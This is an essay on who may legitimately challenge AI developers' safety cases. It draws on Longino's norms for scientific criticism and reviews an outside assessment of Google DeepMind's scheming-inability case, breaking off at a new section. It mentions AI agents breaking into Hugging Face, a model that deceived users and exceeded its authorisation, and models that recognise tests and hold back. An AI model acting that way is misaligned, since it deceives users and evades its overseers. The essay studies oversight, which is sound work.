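# Who May Legitimately Challenge Frontier AI Developers' Safety Cases

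## Safety cases and the outsiders who examine them

A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The nuclear and aerospace industries have relied on safety cases for decades. Since 2024, frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, have begun to adopt the practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The company that wants to train or release a model usually also writes the argument that doing so is safe. Outside criticism is therefore important, but it remains unsettled who is fit to offer it, what critics must be free to see and publish, and when the developer must answer them.

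### The parts of a safety case

A safety case applies only to its stated use and stated setting. Anthropic, which published early sketches of AI safety cases in 2024, adopted a definition from the British government's AI safety institute that ties the argument to a given application in a given environment. For example, an argument that employees can safely use a model inside the company does not show that the public can.

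In an invented example, a developer wants its engineers to use a new model, M, to write code for the next six months. Its safety case has one top claim, two sub-claims that support it, evidence for each sub-claim, and an argument that connects them. A critic can challenge any part with a defeater, which is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence.

| Part | In the example | A possible defeater |
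|---|---|---|
| Top claim | For six months, M will cause no customer outage longer than a day through the code it writes | Engineers also let M run commands on live servers, which the claim leaves out |
| Argument | A long outage needs a flaw that gets past both a human reviewer and the staged release, and two such failures together are very unlikely | One unfamiliar kind of flaw could get past both |
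| Sub-claim 1 | M cannot hide a flaw from a human reviewer | Reviewers in the test expected flaws; on a working day they do not |
| Evidence for 1 | Testers told M to hide familiar kinds of flaw in 200 code changes, and reviewers found all 200 | M may have recognised the test and held back |
| Sub-claim 2 | The staged release, which sends each change to a few customers first, stops any flaw that a reviewer misses | Staff skip the staged release for urgent repairs |
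| Evidence for 2 | Staff released 50 changes with the same kinds of flaw, and the system halted all 50 | The drill took place at a quiet hour |

The developer can answer a defeater with new evidence, for instance by repeating the first test with reviewers who expect nothing. It can also narrow the use by forbidding M from accessing live servers, or leave the defeater open and explain why the conclusion still holds. Assurance 2.0, a method for building and examining such arguments, requires that no credible doubt remain that could change the conclusion. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) applies that method to an AI developer's published case.

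The argument is the easiest part of a safety case to leave out. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published template for AI safety cases in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests on evidence with no argument connecting the two. Without that argument, a reader sees a claim and a test result, and has to guess why the developer thinks the result establishes the claim.

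### From nuclear plants to AI training

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York. The aerospace, automotive, healthcare and high-rise building industries later adopted it. In these industries, safety work begins with the design and continues until the operator retires the system. Engineers identify hazards, decide how much risk is acceptable, change the design to reduce it, and record all of this in the safety case.

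The AI version dates from 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and proposed safety cases as one way to do so. That year, what is now the UK AI Security Institute started a research programme on safety cases, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since written them into their safety policies. Anthropic described its own early texts as sketches of an argument's structure. It wrote that a full case could run to hundreds of pages and would ideally put a bound on the probability of catastrophe.

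Feakins and colleagues argue that AI developers borrowed only part of the original practice. Most of the AI work they surveyed concentrates on deployment, when the developer tests a finished model, finds no dangerous behaviour and concludes that release is safe. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that the tests before release are only one step in the argument that it is safe. The objection is reasonable, though it applies less well to a developer that starts its safety case before training ends.

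On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required" before anyone continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Two months earlier, the company had found that its own AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Ideally, OpenAI wrote, the documentation would amount to a safety case. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings its own complexity.

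The guidelines cover three technical layers: training that discourages misbehaviour, containment that keeps the model inside its test environment, and monitoring that catches what the other two miss. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI publishes safety guidelines for AI training"), Bu Shuqing's article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, also describes the guidelines' procedure for internal criticism. Once the training team has written its safety case, someone else looks for flaws in the argument, independently estimates the risk, and reports the results in a dissent. The training team must respond to the dissent. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. Auditors must have enough access to check that the case holds. If a new problem, such as a security hole, threatens to invalidate the case, OpenAI is to activate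 a plan to pause all affected runs.

On paper this is a serious procedure, and its most useful element is the duty to answer a written dissent. But OpenAI presented the guidelines as early and still under development, and only its own executives hold vetoes. The guidelines also do not extend beyond reinforcement learning to the use of finished models, as The Indian Express noted in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Zvi Mowshowitz judged in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post on his widely read AI blog, that full implementation would put the company far ahead of current practice. But he doubted that even the whole list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and he wanted board members and technical staff to hold vetoes too.

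By 18 November the company was describing safety cases as a process it had already introduced. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before it reaches customers. It names the company's Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board as the bodies for review and oversight.

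### Why the author is a poor judge

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, and to give that evidence too much weight. In the example, the team that built M would naturally test for the flaws it had worked to prevent. It might never think of the live servers, because nobody on the team regards them as part of the project. More honesty would not help, since the team already believes its list of dangers is complete.

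Commercial interest pushes the same way. A model earns nothing until the company releases it, and OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow releases. In September 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. The result can be what safety engineers call "paper safety", a case that exists to approve a decision somebody has already made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Feakins and colleagues discuss, thinks that safety cases harm a developer's own reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

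How much damage these two pressures do is uncertain. *Lessons from External Review* gives both as reasons for outside review but does not measure either, for example by comparing developers' own cases with cases by independent authors. Insiders do sometimes reach unwelcome conclusions. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests found that the model deceived users more than its predecessor had and went beyond what they had authorised. This is real but limited evidence in favour of internal review, because safety and commercial interest pointed in the same direction. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed the decision to the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. A harder test of internal review would be a model that customers would love but that carried a small chance of disaster.

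The developer also has a large advantage because it knows better than any outsider how it trained the model and which tests it tried and dropped. A good arrangement has to get some of that knowledge to people who do not share the developer's stake in the outcome.

### Who the outsiders are

A challenger is any outside party that tests or disputes a developer's safety claim. Seven kinds are active or possible at present.

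- Contracted evaluators test a model by agreement with its developer, usually shortly before release. A few now work inside the company for months as embedded evaluators, an arrangement that OpenAI announced in November 2026, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported.
- Confidential reviewers read unpublished material and accept limits on what they may repeat. The nonprofit METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports in this way. A risk report is a developer's published assessment of the risk from its models, and it serves as a safety case even where it lacks the formal structure.
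- Auditors check a developer's claims and practices against a standard, usually with access to non-public information. California enacted two laws in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, that set up a framework for independent evaluation and audits.
- Government institutes examine models and safety arguments on behalf of the state. The UK AI Security Institute has also published templates for safety cases.
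- Uninvited testers probe a model on their own initiative, often through the same product that customers use.
- Watchdog groups compare a developer's conduct with its promises and with the law, mostly from public documents.
- Academics from other fields bring methods that are older than AI safety. The York engineers and lawyers who wrote *Clear, Compelling Arguments* belong here.

Evaluators who work by agreement with a developer depend on it for access, and often for time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before its release but received four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. SecureBio narrowed the scope of its work. Under a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, evaluations often need 20 business days or more. Daniel Kokotajlo,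 a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Robin Bloomfield, who worked on nuclear safety before AI, observed that people with the necessary expertise will probably have encountered the developers during their careers. These personal ties may make it hard to find one person who is both completely independent and deeply competent.

AI developers have published their own account of what outsiders are for through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry safety body. In July 2026, xAI was the only major developer that was not a member, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. The Forum's report on third-party assessment distinguishes three functions.

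Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. Assessors may rerun its tests, ask whether those tests measure the right thing, or trace the reasoning from the results to the decision. The Forum calls tracing the reasoning a holistic review, which can include analyzing a safety case. Robustness means examining the same safety claims with different methods that the assessor chooses. Red-teamers do this when they test a safety claim by trying to make a system fail. Supplementation means lending the developer skills or staff it lacks, as when a biosecurity specialist designs a test for the company to use.

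The scheme is helpful, but it describes outsiders from the developer's point of view. Supplementation is assistance, and the Forum says it has less to do with evaluating safety claims. The other two functions can produce real criticism, but in the Forum's account the developer engages the assessor at a time and depth the developer considers useful, and provides only the minimum information necessary. The scheme leaves out uninvited testers and watchdog groups.

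### Testing a model and challenging an argument

Most public discussion of outside scrutiny concerns tests. Suppose an evaluator obtains M, repeats the first test with 200 new code changes, and finds that reviewers miss three of the flaws. This result weakens the evidence for sub-claim 1 but provides no evidence about the staged release or the live servers.

Now suppose a critic who has never used M points out that engineers let it run commands on those servers. Every test result is still valid, and the top claim may even be true, since it concerns only the code that M writes. But the case no longer supports giving M to the engineers, because doing so exposes the company to a danger that the claim does not cover. This is a challenge to scope. The external reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case raised concerns of this sort while working mainly from published documents.

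Challengers can also dispute a safety case's logic. The example relies on two barriers, the reviewers and the staged release. If each fails one time in ten, and the failures are independent, both fail together one time in a hundred. But the tests of both barriers used the same familiar kinds of flaw. If M can invent a kind that neither barrier would catch, both fail for the same reason, and the joint failure rate could be as high as one in ten. More tests with familiar flaws would not expose the mistake of assuming independence. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which works through a safety case for a company called RobotCorp, lists this type of defeater. Two of the claims in that case rest on the same evaluation method, so they do not confirm each other independently.

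Even a sound test needs an argument connecting its results to how the model will behave in use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure that results are informative about a model outside the test settings. This is harder still when models can detect that they are being tested. A developer that cites a good result is also assuming that the model will behave the same way in use, and a critic can dispute that assumption without running any tests.

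Criticism based only on documents also has limits. The Forum notes that documents describe the system as its designers intended it, and a reader without access to the model will not discover new ways to bypass its safeguards. Not every defeater invalidates a safety case. In the RobotCorp example, some defeaters remain open, and several that would have invalidated an argument based only on the model's inability do less damage because the company also relies on oversight and other safeguards. A challenger therefore has to show which part of the case a doubt affects and whether the conclusion would change if the doubt were correct.

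A developer can settle some disputes over a test by running it again. An objection to scope or logic rests on reasons alone, and it affects the decision only if the developer takes it up. The philosopher Helen Longino includes such uptake among her norms for criticism.

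## When criticism counts

Longino set out how criticism works in science in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) and *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002). Her account starts from a gap between evidence and conclusions. Suppose scientists observe that a certain hormone and a certain behaviour occur together. As Longino explains in *How Values Can Be Good for Science* (2004), this is evidence that the hormone causes the behaviour only if one also assumes that hormones drive such processes and are not by-products of them. She calls this a background assumption. Scientists with different background assumptions can draw different conclusions from the same data without a mistake in logic.

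Safety cases have the same gap between evidence and conclusion. In the invented example of model M, reviewers found all 200 flaws that M tried to hide. If M was not trying its hardest, this result is not evidence that it cannot hide flaws. Someone who suspects that M recognised the test and held back can accept every number and still reject the conclusion.

People's interests and preferences can enter unnoticed through their background assumptions, which they rarely state. Longino's remedy is criticism from people who assume different things. She therefore holds that objectivity belongs to a community rather than an individual, and that a community's results are more objective the more fully it meets her four norms for criticism.

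Her account also explains why a community needs outsiders. When every member shares an assumption, nobody inside will question it, and Longino warns that the assumption may even become more entrenched because it has survived internal criticism. So the team that built M could overlook the live servers, however good its internal review is.

### Longino's four norms

Longino's essay *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996) states the norms compactly. One is that a community needs publicly recognised venues, such as scientific journals and conferences, where people can criticise its evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning. A journal that printed results but never replies would breach this norm. So would a developer that published a risk report but accepted objections only in private, because nobody else would learn of the objections.

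Critics also need public standards to appeal to. Under these standards, members of the community must attend to criticism that bears on their aims but may ignore other criticism. Anyone may apply the standards, even without sharing all of them, and critics may challenge the standards themselves. A developer would breach this norm if it judged an evaluator's findings against a threshold it had never published, or moved the threshold after seeing the results.

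The norm of equality requires agreement to come from a discussion that includes all relevant perspectives, not from political or economic power. In 1990, Longino identified the exclusion of women and some racial minorities from scientific education and careers as one breach. People's authority on a question may still depend on their training and past record, and in 2002 she renamed the norm "tempered equality". A company would breach it if the chief executive's confidence outweighed a junior tester's evidence, or if staff dismissed a sound objection because its author was outside the AI safety community. Longino also expects communities to seek out dissent and help it develop, not just tolerate it.

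### What counts as an answer

Uptake is the norm that criticism must get a response, and it is the one a developer can most easily appear to meet without doing so. Longino summarises it as "response and change". If a critic shows that an assumption lacks firm support, the community must acknowledge that it is open to doubt and become less confident in it. The community need not abandon the assumption unless it conflicts with accepted data or with the community's values, goals or other assumptions. But a community that listens to criticism for years and never changes its mind about anything fails the norm. Critics must also take account of the replies they receive.

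This means that if a critic objects, for example, that M may have recognised the test and held back, the developer must either give a reasoned defence or change something.

| The developer's reply | Is it uptake? |
|---|---|
| It repeats the test without the clues that might have given it away, and reports the result | Yes. The reply adds evidence on the disputed point |
| It gives reasons to think that M could not have recognised the test | Yes, even if the critic remains unconvinced |
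| It admits that it does not know, and approves M for one month instead of six | Yes. The developer has become less confident and acted accordingly |
| It repeats that reviewers found all 200 flaws | No. The critic never disputed the number |
| It says that its own experts disagree | No. Disagreement is not a reason |

The last reply is common outside AI too. For at least three decades, some feminist economists have argued that mainstream economics pursues too narrow a range of knowledge. In *What counts as relevant criticism?*, Lari (2024) found many texts in which mainstream economists describe their discipline differently, but he does not count them as responses because they contain no counterarguments to the criticism.

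Lari accepts two limits on the duty to answer. Critics should not keep repeating an objection after an adequate reply, and the work of replying should not fall unfairly on a few people. The second limit is harder to apply to a developer because scientists can answer for each other, but often only the developer has the evidence needed to answer a question about its model. If a hundred objections arrive in a week, the developer can reasonably start with those that would change the decision.

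### Criticism of goals

Lari also found a tension within Longino's account. Longino holds that a community's goals should be open to criticism, and that the community must respond by defending or revising them. But she also says that a community only has to answer criticism that is relevant to its goals. Someone who thinks the goals are wrong is not helping the community reach them, so the community could ignore criticism that it is also required to answer.

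The dispute in economics shows how this happens. Many mainstream economists define their subject by its method of modeling how people choose when resources are scarce. The feminist critics want economics to study everything a society does to meet its members' needs, including unpaid care, and to use methods such as interviews and long observation. This work would leave mainstream economists less time for their present goals. Mainstream economists could therefore cite Longino to justify ignoring the critics, and the critics could cite her to demand a reply.

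Lari resolves the tension by separating two levels of discussion. At the first level, people take a goal as given and argue about the means. For example, someone may object that field experiments in poor countries produce results that do not apply elsewhere. This objection assumes that economists want general knowledge. Here it is reasonable to require that criticism serve the community's goals. At the second level, people argue about the goals themselves. Criticism is then relevant if it appeals to a widely accepted purpose of science in general, such as producing knowledge that helps improve society. The feminist criticism meets this condition, so economists are obliged to answer it.

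To make their case, the critics would have to show not only that this work is relevant but also that economists could do it well, that it is worth what economists would have to give up, and that no other discipline is better placed to do it. Lari thinks economists might reasonably reply that the research belongs in sociology.

Lari's distinction is useful for safety cases. A first-level question is whether the tests show that M will cause no outage longer than a day. Second-level questions include whether a day is an acceptable limit and whether the company should use M at all before it understands the model better. Without the distinction, a developer could dismiss these second-level questions as irrelevant to a document about day-long outages.

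It is less clear what second-level critics of a company can appeal to. Scientists broadly agree on what science is for, but a company's owners and the people exposed to its products may not agree on what the company is for. The best substitutes for a shared purpose are probably the law, the developer's own published commitments, and the public's interest in avoiding serious harm. The two levels also call for different critics. Judging whether a test is sound takes technical skill, but the people who would suffer from an outage have as good a claim as any engineer to say how long one is tolerable.

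### Harmful critics

Longino wants to cultivate dissent, but in 2011 the philosopher D. Hicks pointed out that her norms seem to apply to racists and sexists as much as to the people whom science has unjustly shut out. Taken literally, they might require scientists to cultivate Nazi race science. In *Pernicious diversity, neutrality, and right values*, Hicks calls this the problem of pernicious diversity. A present-day example is hereditarianism, which Hicks defines as the attempt to explain, and thereby justify, racial disparities by innate biological differences.

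Philosophers usually reply that racist and sexist scientists have failed at uptake, meaning they have not addressed criticism of their work, so other scientists may exclude them. Hicks doubts that this failure is easy to establish, because the technical literature is large and hereditarians say that their opponents, not they, refuse to respond. Hereditarians could also dispute any method of measuring who has answered whom, which would turn a moral question into an obscure technical one.

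Hicks's main objection is that the reply from uptake "misses the point", because it implies that the problem with Nazi scientists is their closed-mindedness. A Nazi who carefully answered every critic would still hold odious views, and Hicks thinks that is reason enough to marginalise him. Even hereditarians who reject violence provide material that violent movements use to recruit. Hicks proposes that funders, journals and professional societies demand stronger justification before supporting such research, in proportion to the harm they can foresee. This would stop short of a complete ban.

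This solution depends on a controversial value, the equal standing of all people in their social relations. Hicks accepts this but replies that neutrality is also a controversial value. Other philosophers think Longino's account doesn't need the addition. Kristina Rolin argues that tempered equality already rules out racist and sexist ideologies, because they undermine people's intellectual authority based on who they are. *Two Millian Arguments* argues that Longino's approach can address harmful lines of research without the restrictions that the philosopher of science Philip Kitcher proposed.

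Hicks is right that willingness to debate cannot settle every question about whom to include. A skilled critic might answer every objection but intend to use access to M to write malicious software, and the developer would then have good reason to refuse access. But if the same critic finds a real gap in the published safety case, the gap exists regardless of who found it. A risk of harm can justify limiting what a critic sees, and sometimes what anyone publishes, but it does not justify leaving a defeater unanswered. Someone other than the developer should also check such exclusions, because a developer has an interest in judging its best critics to be dangerous.

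### Manufactured doubt

Some critics raise objections mainly to cause delay. Tobacco companies paid for research that questioned the link between smoking and cancer. *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002) reports that opponents of limits on fossil fuels exploited the complexity of climate science to spread public doubt. Such campaigns take up researchers' time and can make them reluctant to state their conclusions firmly. If every criticism deserves a response, a well-funded opponent can keep a research community busy indefinitely.

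In 2015, the philosophers Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner proposed a way to identify harmful dissent. They started from inductive risk, the risk of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis on incomplete evidence. Heather Douglas had shown that this risk also arises when scientists classify their evidence. In the research she studied on dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, scientists had to decide how to classify borderline tissue samples, and their decisions could favour either public health or industry.

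Biddle and Leuschner argued that dissent damages the pursuit of knowledge when four conditions hold together:

- Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences.
- The dissenting research violates established standards.
- The research avoids risks to producers at the expense of risks to the public.
- Those two kinds of risk fall largely on different people.

Tobacco research that played down the danger of smoking is a good example. If the research was wrong, smokers died, while regulation based on a false alarm would mainly have cost the companies money.

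Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann doubt that any such test can reliably separate bad dissent from good. Outsiders can rarely establish a critic's motives, and someone with a bad motive may still have a good argument. Established standards can be mistaken, and then the most valuable dissenters will be among those who violate them. People also disagree about which risks matter most. De Melo-Martín and Intemann fear that a campaign against bad dissent would silence useful critics too. They would rather address the conditions that make bad dissent effective, such as weak public trust in scientists and policy debates in which disagreements about facts hide disagreements about values.

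Their objection is strong against excluding anyone in advance, but weaker against Longino's requirement that critics take account of replies, because observers can check whether critics do this without knowing their motives. If a critic raises an objection, receives a reasoned answer and then repeats the objection unchanged, the community can point to its earlier answer and move on. An opponent with enough money can still always produce new objections, and each needs at least a brief look. But the requirement lets the community stop listening to bad critics because of their conduct, without making good critics prove their sincerity first.

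Safety cases also reverse the roles in the tobacco dispute, where companies contested evidence of danger. An AI developer asserts that its system is safe, and outsiders contest that claim. If an outsider is wrong, the main harm is usually a delay for the developer, so the conditions that Biddle and Leuschner describe will seldom apply. They are more likely to apply to research that a developer funds to discredit a finding of danger. Their test would also miss a rival company that paid for baseless objections to delay a competitor's release, because the false alarm would mainly harm the competitor. In both situations, readers need to know who paid, and they still need to examine the argument.

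### From science to safety cases

Longino wrote about scientific communities, and a company deciding whether to release a product is not one. A developer could fairly say that it never agreed to follow scientific norms. But a developer that publishes a safety case is asking other people to believe a claim, and often to bear the consequences if it is false. Even if Longino's norms do not bind the developer, they help others judge how much trust the safety case deserves, though they need some additions for that purpose.

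Critics of a safety case need access to evidence, which none of Longino's four norms explicitly requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that scientists repeat only some experiments and accept many results on trust. Companies in industries such as pharmaceuticals have withheld or distorted results. Carole Lee and colleagues want journal editors to do more to make researchers provide raw data, so that reviewers can review properly. An AI developer controls even more of what a reviewer would need, including the model, the records of its behaviour and the results of any dropped tests. A critic with a respected venue but no access can find errors in the argument, but cannot discover that the developer left out a bad result.

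Some secrecy is justified, because a full description of how to get past a model's safeguards could help an attacker. But secrecy also prevents the public from seeing whether the developer answered its critics. A reviewer who reads the confidential material can report on it, but everyone else must rely on that person's judgement, which makes the reviewer's independence more important. At the least, the reviewer should be free to publish a conclusion and to say what kind of material is missing.

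Timing matters more for safety cases than it does in most science. Longino expects a community's beliefs to change over time in response to criticism, but she sets no deadline. Developers may decide on a release within days, and SecureBio had only four business days with GPT-6 Astra. An excellent answer to criticism six months later would not help people the model had already harmed. Uptake of criticism therefore has to come before the decision, or while the developer can still reverse it. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, is irreversible because the company cannot recall the copies.

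Somebody also has to judge whether an answer is good enough. In science the wider community does this gradually, and Hicks's example of hereditarianism shows that the dispute can still last for decades. A developer that decides for itself that its answer to critics is good enough is judging its own case.

The most important difference is that much of the risk falls on people outside the company. Suppose a short delay would cost a developer $10 million and remove the danger of an accident. The accident would cost $10 billion, of which the developer would pay $1 billion. If the developer counts only its own losses, it should release the model whenever the chance of an accident is below 1 percent, because 1 percent of $1 billion is $10 million. If it counts everyone's losses, the chance has to be below 0.1 percent. An honest team that estimated the chance at 0.5 percent would release the model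 on the first calculation and wait on the second.

The philosopher Torsten Wilholt makes a related point about research in general, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Researchers have to trade one kind of error against another when they choose their methods. Anyone who relies on the results is therefore trusting the researchers to be honest and competent, and to weigh the consequences of error as he or she would. Even if the public doesn't doubt a developer's honesty, it has little reason to trust the developer to weigh those consequences as the public would.

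This is a good argument for giving people who bear the risk a say in setting the standard. Kristin Shrader-Frechette has argued for including the public in deliberations about exposure limits for pollutants, especially radioactive materials. Some regulators also apply versions of the precautionary principle under which those who introduce a substance must show that it is safe, rather than critics having to show that it is harmful. For a safety case, this means a serious unanswered objection counts against release.

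Tempered equality alone would not guarantee the public this role, because it allows a community to give trained people more authority. Sample (2023) argues in *Critical Contextual Empiricism and the Politics of Knowledge* that any theory of how to produce knowledge excludes some people almost immediately. Those excluded are not always acting in bad faith or incapable of reasoning, and they often belong to the public that the research affects. He cites the AIDS treatment activists of the 1980s, who had to fight the biomedical establishment for credibility. Laypeople may have little to add on whether a test of M measured the right thing, but they have much more to add on which failures matter and how much risk is acceptable. A developer that consults only technical reviewers will not hear those views.

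### Five questions for every challenge

The norms and these additions lead to five questions about any challenge to a safety case. The answers help readers judge how much they can learn from criticism or from its absence. For example, if the developer picked a reviewer and showed them very little, a report that found no problems is weak evidence of safety. Readers cannot tell from the answers whether an objection is correct, because a rival's paid critic with no access may find a fatal flaw that a well-placed reviewer misses.

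- **Who chose the challenger?** A developer that picks its own critics may pick people who share its assumptions, even without meaning to. An independent body's choice is better protection against this. Challengers who choose themselves are free of the developer's influence over selection, but nobody has checked their competence.
- **Who paid?** A fee does not prove bias, and careful work costs money. It matters more whether the payer can withhold the rest of the fee, or the next contract, after an unwelcome finding. The question applies equally to money from rivals and campaign groups.
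- **What could they see?** Access can range from published documents to the model itself, internal records and conversations with staff. The right amount depends on the claim in dispute. The live-server objection to M needs only a description of how engineers use the model, whereas a critic who wants to know whether the company dropped an embarrassing test needs its records.
- **What could they publish?** A developer may have the right to delay a report, remove passages or block it altogether. Some removals protect the public. Readers can allow for them if the challenger may say that something is missing and whether it would change the conclusion.
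- **Did the developer have to answer?** The duty may come from a law, a contract or the company's own policy, or there may be no duty beyond the wish to avoid embarrassment. A useful duty specifies that the answer must give reasons and arrive before the decision, and it names someone outside the company to judge whether the answer is adequate. A developer that must reply, but may reply with anything, is hardly more accountable than one that may stay silent.

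## An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case, made without access

In May 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published an argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. They assumed that the model might have bad aims and argued that it lacked the ability to act on them unnoticed. Almost a year later, six outsiders published a review of this safety case, working from public documents. Their review is a good test of how much critics can find without access to the model or the company's records.

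### The argument

Google DeepMind's top claim was that Gemini 2.5 Pro "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". It argued that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause such harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them. The first is stealth, the ability to pursue an objective without raising suspicion, at the level of the most skilled humans. The second is at least basic situational awareness, which is a model's ability to reason about itself and its surroundings and to use that knowledge to reach a goal.

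Write H for "the model could cause severe harm", S for "it has top human-level stealth" and A for "it has basic situational awareness". The argument is then:

- If H, then both S and A.
- Not S, or not A.
- Therefore, not H.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to show that a premise is false or poorly supported. The most important premise is that severe harm requires both abilities. If a model could do severe harm without much stealth, evidence that it lacks stealth would not show that it is safe. The reviewers therefore wanted Google DeepMind to show that the model lacks both abilities. This would strengthen the safety case if either ability alone were dangerous, but not if a model could do severe harm with neither.

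Google DeepMind argued by analogy to employees that an AI system would need exceptional stealth to sabotage or take over a company. Supervision has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from doing so, and an AI system supervised at least as closely would need comparable skill.

Tests supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the abilities. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the company's technical report, gives the results for a preview version of the model. Across 50 trials, the model never succeeded on eight of the 11 situational awareness tests. It performed moderately on stealth, with low success rates on three of the five tests.

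### The reviewers and their method

Stephen Barrett led the review, with a team from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI (which evaluates AI companies' safety frameworks), and City St George's, University of London. Each member worked on it about one day a week for three months, for a total of roughly four person-months. They chose the project themselves, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* lists no funder. Google DeepMind clarified its top claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end. METR had closer contact with Anthropic when it reviewed the company's risk reports, and it published those reviews.

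The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method that team member Robin Bloomfield had developed with the computer scientist John Rushby. It requires a safety case to include a separate justification for each step of its argument. An examiner then checks whether the argument holds as written, searches for defeaters, and judges whether any remaining doubts are small enough to accept.

In practice, the review went as follows:

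1. Each member read the safety case alone and wrote down any doubts, so that nobody's first impression influenced the others.
2. The team asked what decision the case supported, what exactly it claimed, which system it covered and for how long.
3. They built their own description of the system and their own list of ways it could cause severe harm. From these they judged how rigorous the case needed to be.
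4. Two members examined the logic of every element, taking one branch each, and then criticised each other's work.
5. Members weighed the test results, read the literature that Google DeepMind had cited and looked for counter-examples.
6. The team developed its most promising objections into counter-cases.

Many of the later findings had already come up as doubts during the first reading. Members with more experience of AI and safety engineering spotted more of them. The later steps mainly turned these doubts into specific objections that Google DeepMind could answer.

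Bloomfield's role also gave the team an interest in showing that Assurance 2.0 works. The team's judgement that the review was valuable therefore needs more caution than its individual objections, which readers can check against the published case.

### What Google DeepMind left undefined

The safety case concerns "severe harm" but does not define it. In a separate paper from April 2025, Google DeepMind described severe harms as incidents that significantly harm humanity, and said society should decide where the threshold lies. That position has some merit, but nobody can check whether a model is incapable of severe harm without knowing what counts. The reviewers therefore drew on a New York law and a British government risk scale to set their own threshold: a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

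The safety case was also unclear about which system it covered. "AI model" could mean the language model alone, or the model together with its tools, its memory and the software that directs it. The reviewers listed 11 components of the system, including access controls, safety monitors and the people who assign and approve the model's work. Google DeepMind's tests covered only one of these, the language model. A model with little information about its surroundings may get much more from documents that an employee gives it, and a test of the language model alone would not detect this.

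Google DeepMind was just as vague about the setting. It said that the case applied to internal deployment, but not whether that meant its own staff or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The difference matters because Google runs Search, Android and a large cloud business, and a faulty change to any of these could affect far more people than a mistake in a research laboratory.

*Lessons from External Review* also lists documents that normally accompany a safety case in aviation or car manufacturing, such as a hazard log and a target for acceptable risk. Google DeepMind published none of these with its paper. It may have them internally, but a reviewer without access cannot tell whether the company kept an analysis private or never did it. The reviewers recommend that developers who withhold evidence state that the evidence exists and explain its role in the argument.

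### Does severe harm require exceptional stealth?

The reviewers tested the analogy with employees by looking for people who had caused great damage under ordinary supervision. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows machines and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. In both cases, ordinary controls failed to stop a single damaging change to a powerful system, even though nobody needed to hide anything.

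Only the CrowdStrike outage fully supports the reviewers' point. Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both events were accidents, whereas Google DeepMind was concerned with deliberate and covert action. The CrowdStrike outage still disproves the safety case's general claim that people under default oversight cannot cause severe harm, although the company could reply that it meant only deliberate harm. But if a careless change can get past the checks, a deliberately harmful one may not need exceptional stealth to do the same.

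The reviewers briefly mention a case that fits better. In 2008, the French bank Société Générale lost billions of euros after one of its traders deliberately hid his positions while under the bank's supervision. The reviewers say this did not take top human-level skill. Google DeepMind could dispute that, but the example addresses the right question, and a fuller study of such insiders would have strengthened the review.

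Google DeepMind cited expert consensus that severe harm requires at least basic situational awareness, but its two sources support this claim less strongly than the company suggested. One, by Ajeya Cotra, supports the view that deliberate scheming requires some awareness but does not specify how much. The other, by Richard Ngo and colleagues, also discusses failures that require no such awareness, such as a model learning the wrong goal in training. The reviewers found this by reading the cited sources, which required no special access.

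### How much the tests prove

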